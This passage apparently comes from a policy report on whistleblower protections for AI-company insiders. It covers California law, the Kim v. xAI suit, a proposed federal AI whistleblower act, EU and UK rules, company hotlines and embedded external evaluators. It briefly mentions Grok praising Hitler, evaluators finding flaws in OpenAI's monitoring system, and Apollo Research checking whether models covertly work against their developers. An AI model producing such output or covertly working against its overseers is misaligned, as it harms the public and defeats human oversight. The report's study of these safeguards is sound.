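Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has also created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, including reports under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason.

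A whistleblower must still have made a protected report. If our engineer had complained only to a journalist, her claim would fail before the first step.

### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX may test some of these rules. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed it in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, and the *Complaint* (2026) gives only his side of events.

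Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and says he lived in the office for his first four months. The company promoted him that December. From then on, according to the complaint, he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety and that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless" and, another time, that "AI will kill us all anyway".

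In June 2025 Kim began studying Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent xAI's legal department a report saying that Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups, and he later presented his findings to Musk.

On Friday 12 September, Kim gave Musk an update. The following Monday, the week Kim was due to present his work to the company's leaders, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Ba also allegedly made a series of false accusations and then took them back. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for firing him. According to Kim, Hendrycks called him later that night and said Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing.

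#### What he is suing for

The complaint makes five claims:

1. Retaliation for reporting violations of law, under section 1102.5.
2. Retaliation under section 98.6, which has the 90-day presumption.
3. Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a rule that courts developed to stop employers from firing people for reasons that harm the public.
4. Unfair competition, because xAI allegedly gained an advantage by breaking employment law.
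5. Breach of the duty to deal fairly under his employment contract, because xAI allegedly fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

Kim is seeking lost pay and benefits, compensation for distress, punitive damages and legal fees. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026 and, according to the complaint, took on its liabilities.

#### How strong the case looks

The timing helps Kim, because his report to the legal department and his update to Musk both came well within 90 days of his dismissal. Ba, who fired him, also received a copy of the report, so xAI would find it hard to argue that Ba didn't know about it. If Ba did keep changing his reason for the dismissal, that would help Kim too. Kim can describe the accusations that he says Ba made and withdrew in the meeting, and Hendrycks can describe what Ba told him afterwards. Neither is a neutral witness, since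 Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had named Kim its president a week before the suit.

It is harder to say whether Kim was reporting violations of law. He doesn't have to prove that xAI broke a law, but he must have had reasonable cause to believe it did. The complaint cites a federal statute against spreading instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The part it relies on applies only to someone who knows that the recipient intends to use the instructions for a violent crime, and a company seldom knows this about a chatbot's users. For discrimination, the complaint cites a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a ban that a company could violate.

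Kim's consumer protection argument looks better. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. Whether that belief was reasonable will depend on what xAI had promised and what his tests found. His earliest complaint, in December 2024, was that safety had too few resources and too little support, which a court could easily see as a disagreement about priorities rather than a report of illegal conduct.

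xAI might also say that Ba thought the project was going badly, or that the two men simply didn't get on. The complaint itself provides some material for the second explanation. It says Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim's reports to Musk may have threatened Ba's standing. If Ba fired him to stop those reports, that could still be retaliation. Messages about Kim's performance from before August 2025 would help to show whether Ba already wanted him to leave.

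#### Why he can't use SB 53

Ba fired Kim on 15 September 2025, two weeks before the governor signed SB 53 and three and a half months before it took effect. The complaint doesn't rely on SB 53.

It might have helped Kim only partly. He collected data on catastrophic risks after joining the safety team, so he would probably have been a covered employee by the time he was fired. His warnings about biological weapons might have met the catastrophic-risk test, but his report on racial bias, which he was working on when he lost his job, almost certainly would not have. If he was actually fired over that report, he would still have had to rely on California's general law.

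#### Where the case stands

Neither company immediately responded to CNA's request for comment, and Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also reported no formal comment from either. It says Ba left xAI in February 2026 for a post at the University of Toronto. No defence, settlement or ruling in the case appears to have become public since, so Kim's allegations are still untested.

If Kim signed an arbitration agreement, as many American employees do, the companies may try to move the dispute into private arbitration. All eight SpaceX engineers who sued after the 2022 open letter had signed one. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court let them stay in court anyway, but it relied on a law about disputes related to sexual harassment, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit*. Kim alleges nothing of that kind. If his case went to arbitration, he could still win compensation, but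 the public might never see the report he sent to xAI's lawyers or hear Ba's explanation for firing him.

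## Proposed federal law, and the rules in Europe and Britain

An engineer in San Francisco who tests AI models has decent protection if she warns officials about biological weapons, but a colleague who trains the same models and learns of the same results has none unless the company is also breaking a law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would treat them alike. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House of Representatives has a matching bill.

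Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives earlier examples, including nuclear energy and the airlines. The AI bill takes much of its procedure from the airline law.

### What the bill would do

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. Unlike SB 53, it has no computing threshold and isn't limited to safety staff, so a recruiter who came across an alarming email would qualify. These people could report:

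- a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI;
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Like SB 53, the bill protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be mistaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies is almost a textbook example of a report about a security lapse. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, which looks dated now that some word processors include a frontier model.

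#### "Substantial and specific danger"

This phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a police chief who had warned that her force was too small. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

The engineer's report fits this standard well. Biological weapons could kill many people, the danger begins when the company releases the model, and she has test results relevant to how likely the harm is. Jacob Coxon's warning describes a worse harm, but its timing is vague and experts disagree widely about its likelihood. A court might well find that danger substantial but not specific.

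The standard is also much easier to meet than SB 53's catastrophic-risk test, because it sets no minimum number of casualties. A model that gave terrorists effective advice on conventional explosives could meet it, and so could a chatbot that harmed teenagers in separate incidents.

#### Who may receive a report

An employee could go to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or act. It is less clear whether a company's outside directors count, since they don't obviously "work for" the company. This could matter in cases like that of Aschenbrenner, who sent his memo to board members.

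Journalists, the public and external evaluators are not on the list. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so an employer could argue that someone who copied files illegally has no claim.

#### The route to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would proceed as follows:

1. File a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill adopts the airline law's procedure, which allows only 90 days for this.
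2. Show that the report contributed to the retaliation, after which the employer faces the same heavy burden of proof as in California.
3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

The first deadline, for complaining to the Labor Department, is easy to overlook. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for claims, but in the bill that period applies to the court action. An employee can sue within six years of the retaliation or, apparently, within three years of discovering the important facts if that is later, up to a limit of ten years. These longer periods are unlikely to help someone who missed the first deadline.

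An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose the company fires our engineer, who earns $400,000 a year, and she is out of work for 18 months. Her $600,000 in lost salary would double to $1.2 million. If another $3 million of shares would have vested in that time and the court counted them as back pay, she would get $7.2 million. For senior staff, whether shares count as back pay could matter far more than the doubling.

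The bill would override any contract in which employees waive these rights, including an agreement to go to arbitration first. If it had been law when xAI fired Devin Kim, an arbitration agreement could not have stopped Kim from taking a claim under the bill to court.

### A danger that breaks no law

For the engineer, the bill would mostly add better remedies and more officials she could report to. It would make a much bigger difference to her colleague in pretraining, who has no protection now, and a tester in a state with weaker laws would gain as much as the colleague. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important effect.

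The awkward wording about the company's response could undermine it, though. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI named after the bill, point out that a whistleblower might have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. No other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. The bill also doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could claim that almost anything it did was appropriate, however feeble.

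Our engineer's company could make a fairly good case that it responded appropriately, because it described the test results honestly and followed its published policy. A first warning raises another difficulty. If she tells her manager about the danger and he fires her that afternoon, the company had not yet failed to respond when she spoke.

The reasonable-belief standard should reduce the problem, since she would need only good grounds to think the response inadequate. But the phrase still gives the company's lawyers another point to argue, and Gitau and colleagues are probably right that Congress should delete it. The bill would then protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, whatever the company had done about it.

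### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's office publicised a letter from 22 groups asking the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. More than a year after introducing it, the sponsors started looking for a faster way to pass it.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them to that bill because Congress passes it every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

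In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This lets the Senate skip the usual debate and votes unless a senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so presumably somebody did. Legal 500 doesn't name the senator, and no public explanation has been found.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican, had blocked another AI bill by the same procedure on 16 September, but his objection to that bill is poor evidence that he also blocked Grassley's. The earlier bill, from John Kennedy of Louisiana, would have required an emergency off-switch in advanced models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that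 analyses prescriptions. That objection doesn't carry over well to Grassley's bill, which requires nothing of a company's products.

#### The Great American AI Act

A rival approach would make whistleblower protection one part of a much larger law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues treat its whistleblower protections as weaker than Grassley's.

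The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. That could remove the duties in SB 53 that give California employees specific violations to report. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition had already asked Congress to pass Grassley's bill as a federal minimum and leave state protections in place, arguing that the bill would achieve little without meaningful AI laws. That argument is reasonable, but the draft would replace some of the state duties with federal ones. Whether employees gained or lost would depend mainly on how the federal duties compared with California's.

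Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the Frontier Act in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

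#### What happens in January

At the start of December 2026, Grassley's bill had not become law, and Congress was still working on the final defence bill. If Congress passes a defence bill that includes the whistleblower amendment and the president signs it, the protections will become law even if Grassley's separate bill does not pass.

This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Members can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number, goes back to a committee and needs new cosponsors.

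Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This could help the bill, since three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats. But it would compete for time with broader AI proposals, and President Trump could veto it. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats don't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. A modest bill with Republican sponsors may have a better chance than a sweeping one.

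### What critics want to add

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it leaves three large gaps. One is that it would not penalize a company for merely asking staff to sign a silencing contract. An employee who reports can defeat the contract later, but someone still deciding whether to call a regulator may not know that. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits imposing such a contract, even if nobody has relied on it. One company paid $18 million in a case under that rule in the 2024 financial year. A similar rule for AI would apply before the contract had deterred anyone, and it seems the most useful of the proposed additions.

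The bill also leaves out people whom the AI company doesn't pay. METR took no money from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so its researchers were neither OpenAI's employees nor its contractors. If one of them had told Congress that OpenAI was misdescribing its test results, OpenAI could have cut off METR's access without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. That would help METR but not an academic who tests a public chatbot without an agreement and loses the account.

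Definitions like these decided many whistleblower cases under an earlier law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the protections, objected to this reading. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

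The last of the three gaps is that the bill never mentions equity, so it isn't certain that cancelling a former employee's vested shares, as OpenAI's exit papers once threatened, would count as retaliation. But the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", and a court could easily apply that to shares. It might be harder to persuade the court to value shares in a private company, or to count unvested shares. Congress could settle both points by adding a sentence or two to the bill.

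Gitau and colleagues propose several other changes. The table sets some of them against the objections that a company might raise.

| Proposed change | Current text of the bill | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Presume retaliation if punishment comes within 90 days of a report | Employee must show that the report contributed | Someone expecting dismissal could report first to trigger the presumption |
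| Fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation | No fine | A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million over one employee |
| Protect reports that a company broke a state AI law | Federal law only | Federal judges would have to interpret a patchwork of state rules |
| Forbid retaliation through an employee's visa | No mention of visas | None that is very persuasive |
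| Protect going public if other channels fail or the danger is imminent | Officials and managers only | Nobody can take a secret back after publication |

They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the whistleblower had reported a danger to the public. That seems excessive, because it is often hard to tell discipline from retaliation, and managers who feared prison might not dare dismiss anyone who had ever complained.

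### The case for narrower protection

Supporters of broad protection point out that AI companies know far more about their products' dangers than anyone else does. Senator Coons made this argument when he backed the bill (Senator Coons's office, 2025). The bill would also burden companies less than most AI regulation. It would not delay a model or require a test, and a company that doesn't punish its staff for reporting would have to do almost nothing to comply.

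Companies' best reply is that an employee could take a trade secret to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber. A member who read out the design of a new model might face no legal consequences, while the company lost something worth billions. This is unlikely, but a company can't insure itself against it. Congress could reduce the risk by naming a few committees with secure rooms and trained staff to receive technical secrets, and letting other members hear only a general account.

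National security is a related worry. In September 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders who might steal or tamper with models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company that suspects an employee of spying needs to act quickly, but might hesitate if the employee had just filed a safety complaint. Grassley's bill lets the company act if it can prove that it would have done so without the complaint, and evidence of spying should be enough for that. It may also improve security by protecting employees who report poor defences.

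Weak and tactical complaints are harder to rule out. Someone who expects to lose their job could send a regulator a safety report with little evidence behind it, then threaten to sue once dismissed. The company may prefer to settle even if it expects to win. Suppose it would spend $500,000 defending the case and has a 5 per cent chance of losing $4 million. Settling for anything under $700,000 would then cost less on average than fighting, even though the complaint is probably worthless. Double back pay raises the amount a company would pay to settle, and a presumption of retaliation would raise it further.

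Requiring a reasonable belief in a *specific* danger should filter out many of these complaints. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found no sign that the much stronger incentives in health care had produced more frivolous suits. But AI staff can find a danger to complain about more easily than most workers, because their employers publish long lists of them.

Companies mostly let external evaluators in voluntarily, and they might invite fewer if each evaluator gained a legal right to tell Congress what they saw. OpenAI has already limited what METR could examine. This risk is a good reason to require access by law before, or at the same time as, protecting evaluators. It is a much weaker reason to leave employees unprotected, since a company can't build a model without them.

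The case for protecting reports to officials seems much stronger than the case against, as long as the officials can keep the information secret. The objections apply more strongly to a general right to publish.

### The European Union

EU law achieves a similar result by making it a legal duty to control some dangers and protecting people who report breaches of that duty. It does not protect warnings about danger as such.

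The EU protects whistleblowers through the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states had to write into their national laws. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the Directive to breaches of the act itself. Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the facts also fell within one of the listed fields.

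The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

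Suppose our engineer worked in Paris. Being honest about the test results would not fully protect her company, because it would also have a duty to mitigate the risk. If it released the model without adequate safeguards, she could reasonably believe that it was breaking the AI Act. Her report, which most American law would not protect, would then be an ordinary report of a breach. Her case would be weaker if the company were still developing the model, since the act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

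#### Who has protection, and from what

The Directive covers more people than Grassley's bill. Besides employees, it protects self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It would probably cover many external evaluators, though some unpaid researchers might have trouble showing that they learned of the breach through work.

If a whistleblower suffers harm after making a report, the law presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer has to show that it acted on justified grounds. A contract can't waive these rights. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to, which partly closes the gap that Sayidali and colleagues found in the American bill.

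The Directive allows someone who meets its conditions to disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to think that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach. The engineer could describe the biological weapons results, but would find it hard to justify handing over the model's design as well.

#### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Insiders can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and they don't have to tell their employer first. Staff can ask them further questions through an encrypted inbox.

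An engineer in San Francisco could also use the channel, and the Commission could act on her report, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell models in Europe. But European employment protection would hardly help her if the company then fired her in California. Most people who build frontier models are in the same position.

#### Going public

Unlike the American laws, the Directive also protects some people who go to the press or post online. It does so if:

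- they first reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which usually means three months, or six in some cases;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or do little good, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

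This is close to the Right to Warn signatories' 2024 request that companies let staff publish when other processes fail. If the company planned to release the model on Friday and the engineer in Paris found out on Wednesday, she might be able to go straight to a newspaper. She would still have to show good grounds for thinking that there was a breach and that the danger was imminent. Coxon would have struggled to meet the first requirement with his posts, because he accused nobody of breaking a particular law.

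The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes slightly further in one respect. One of its examples of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company does not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks, whether or not there has been a breach. But the code is voluntary and this is only an example, so an employee would be unwise to depend on it.

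### Britain

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the Directive, and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. Despite its age, the act fits AI insiders' warnings well, because a worker can report that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" even if nobody has broken a law. The worker must reasonably believe both that this is so and that the disclosure is in the public interest.

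The word "likely" is hard to apply to AI. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind in London thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of enabling a deadly attack. The attack is not likely in that sense. The researcher could answer that a 10 per cent risk of an attack already puts people in danger, so the release is very likely to *endanger* them. That seems the better reading, but no tribunal appears to have applied it to AI.

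The worker must also disclose information, not just an opinion. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required a disclosure to contain enough facts to tend to show the danger. "This model gave working instructions in 14 of 20 tests, and we release it on Thursday" would easily meet that test, but "AI may kill us all" probably would not.

#### Telling a regulator or a newspaper

Workers gain protection most easily by telling their employer or a lawyer. They can also go to a body on an official list if the matter falls within that body's field and they reasonably believe the information is substantially true. The list includes the data protection and workplace safety regulators, and members of Parliament for matters in any listed body's field. Britain has no general AI regulator, so a researcher worried about biological weapons would have to work out which listed body covers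 them.

A worker may go to the press under stricter conditions. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain, and the worker must believe it is substantially true. Usually the worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a listed body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", as it surely would be if there were good evidence that a model was about to help people make biological weapons.

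A British whistleblower could therefore lose protection by accepting payment for an interview. But the act makes an exception for rewards that another law provides, so an official bounty would not count as personal gain.

#### What a dismissed worker can win

In Britain, a tribunal can award a dismissed whistleblower unlimited compensation, which matters for people with valuable shares. Within seven days of losing their job, they can also apply for an order that keeps their pay coming until the hearing. As in the American bill, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But a company commits no offence by writing a contract that tries to, so the contract can still frighten people who don't know the law.

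Proving the reason for a dismissal is harder in Britain than in California, because the disclosure must be the main reason, not just a contributing factor. A researcher found to have been fired mostly for using disappearing messages and partly for reporting a danger could win in California but lose a claim for unfair dismissal in London.

Until 2013, British law required workers to make most disclosures in good faith, so an employer could defeat a whistleblower's claim by proving a grudge, even if the report was true. Parliament then removed that condition. A whistleblower who acts out of spite now keeps the protection, but the tribunal can reduce the compensation by up to a quarter.

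## Where insiders can take a concern

Legal protection often depends on whom an insider tells, so the choice of recipient can matter as much as the evidence. An engineer in San Francisco who finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with biological weapons could go to at least eight kinds of recipient. Most of those who could stop the release within a day work for her employer. The company has less control over outside recipients, but few of them could stop the release quickly.

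### The manager

Her manager could order more tests or ask for a delay the same day. OpenAI asks staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* to use "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible", which is sensible advice for most problems. But the conversation isn't confidential, and the manager may have made the decision she objects to. Devin Kim says the xAI supervisor who brushed off his warnings also fired him.

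Safety staff have a further difficulty, because finding dangers is their job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting better statutes, warn that an employer may argue that safety staff who reported a problem were "merely doing their job" and so weren't whistleblowers. California's general whistleblower law rules out that argument, but some other states' laws don't. A dated message to a manager that describes the danger and asks for a delay is useful anywhere, because the manager can't later deny receiving the warning.

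### The internal hotline

OpenAI opened an anonymous, 24-hour Integrity Line in April 2024, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. The current version of the policy covers possible breaches of the law or company policy, and anything that could seriously threaten the health or safety of customers, society or OpenAI itself. It also has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns. The engineer could therefore use the policy even though nobody has broken a law.

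OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. That is a good rule, but it can't help much if the details of a report reveal who wrote it. If only four people have seen a set of biological weapons test results, anyone who reads a complaint about those results can narrow the author down to those four.

The investigators are also OpenAI's own staff. On a web page introducing the policy, OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations. Security investigators also questioned the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. Nothing suggests that the company has used hotline reports to hunt for leakers, but an employee might reasonably worry that it could.

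AIWI found three main weaknesses in OpenAI's policy:

- The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might be unable to enforce it as a contract. (Any protection in law would still apply.)
- OpenAI does not promise to refrain from using attorney-client privilege, which can keep an investigation run by lawyers out of court. A whistleblower who sued might never learn what the investigators had concluded.
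- The separation between the investigators and the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives is unclear.

AIWI gave OpenAI its review of the 2024 policy, and the company replied that it was already working on a revision. OpenAI published an expanded version in January 2026.

#### How the companies compare

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. In the October 2024 version of those rules, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. The route to the board is an advantage, but a channel for reporting breaches doesn't obviously fit our engineer's concern, because her company's policy permits the release.

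According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. Their staff still have places to take a concern. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, and American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety staff, but it doesn't require them to show the public how it works.

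The table's last column gives each company's score out of 10 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as AIWI reports it. The score is for stating publicly whether the company's contracts can stop staff from raising safety concerns, so Google can score 7 without a published whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Published policy | Anonymous reports | Investigator | Promise not to retaliate | Contract score |
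|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, including safety risks | Yes | Its own compliance, legal, personnel and security staff | Yes, perhaps not binding | 7 |
| Anthropic | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Officer in charge of that policy, with a route to the board | Yes | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | General code of conduct only | At least for accounting | Not public for AI safety | In the general code | 7 |
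| Meta | General code of conduct only | At least for accounting | Not public for AI safety | In the general code | 0 |
| xAI | None, according to AIWI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |

Ganz and Koch think an internal channel should be independent of executives and the legal team, preferably with the board in charge. They also want the company to give whoever files a report monthly updates, as SB 53 already requires of large developers. None of this guarantees that staff will trust the channel. A company could help outsiders judge the channel by publishing how many reports it received each year, how many it upheld and how many of the people who filed them still worked there.

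#### Whether internal systems reduce misconduct

Evidence from other industries suggests that frequent use of internal hotlines is a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports at listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years.

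The study can't show that the hotlines caused the difference. Staff probably report more at companies whose managers already listen, and those managers may also be better at avoiding lawsuits. But the study is still a strong reason not to treat a rise in complaints as bad news.

Whistleblowers' share of fraud detection is harder to establish. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article, say whistleblower protections exposed 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Those figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers. In that survey, organisations with hotlines detected 47 per cent of their frauds through tips, and those without them 28 per cent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited employees with only about 17 per cent, but they studied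 very large frauds at very large companies.

Most hotline reports are also about familiar problems such as harassment and theft. An investigator who can recognize a false expense claim may have no idea whether a model's answers about a virus are dangerous. Lawsuits are a poor measure of whether an AI company handles its most serious warnings well, because a company could release our engineer's model and not be sued until somebody used it.

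### The board

Insiders can take a concern to the board, whose directors can overrule the chief executive. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that left its nonprofit parent in control of safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that these decisions include how soon to resume training and testing after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. It also sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't supervising the company closely enough.

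But directors are part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. Directors owe their duties to the company and may feel obliged to tell its lawyers who contacted them. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sending his memo to the board. Some boards also have little power over the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace a director who sides with a whistleblower.

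### External evaluators

An external evaluator can understand a technical warning better than most directors and may already have access to the systems involved. It can't order the company to do anything, but it may be able to publish what it finds.

That ability is fairly new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR worked with early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under an NDA, that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that this work was not an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

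After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October 2026 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Under one proposal, company staff would watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

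#### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

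Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms.
2. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
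3. The top tier, so far only METR, adds access close to an employee's.

Our engineer could speak fairly freely to METR if she worked at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. She could presumably discuss the biological weapons results, since they reveal nothing about the model's architecture. The day before the announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff. These would be a valuable addition, because encouraging staff to talk doesn't guarantee that managers won't find out who did.

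Redactions can still remove a great deal. In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as disclosing that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk", so readers at least knew that findings were missing.

#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had tried a much more restrictive arrangement over the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine its monitoring system. Both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI computers that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it.

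On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are fairly narrow:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi reports that it has a team of six for four months.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
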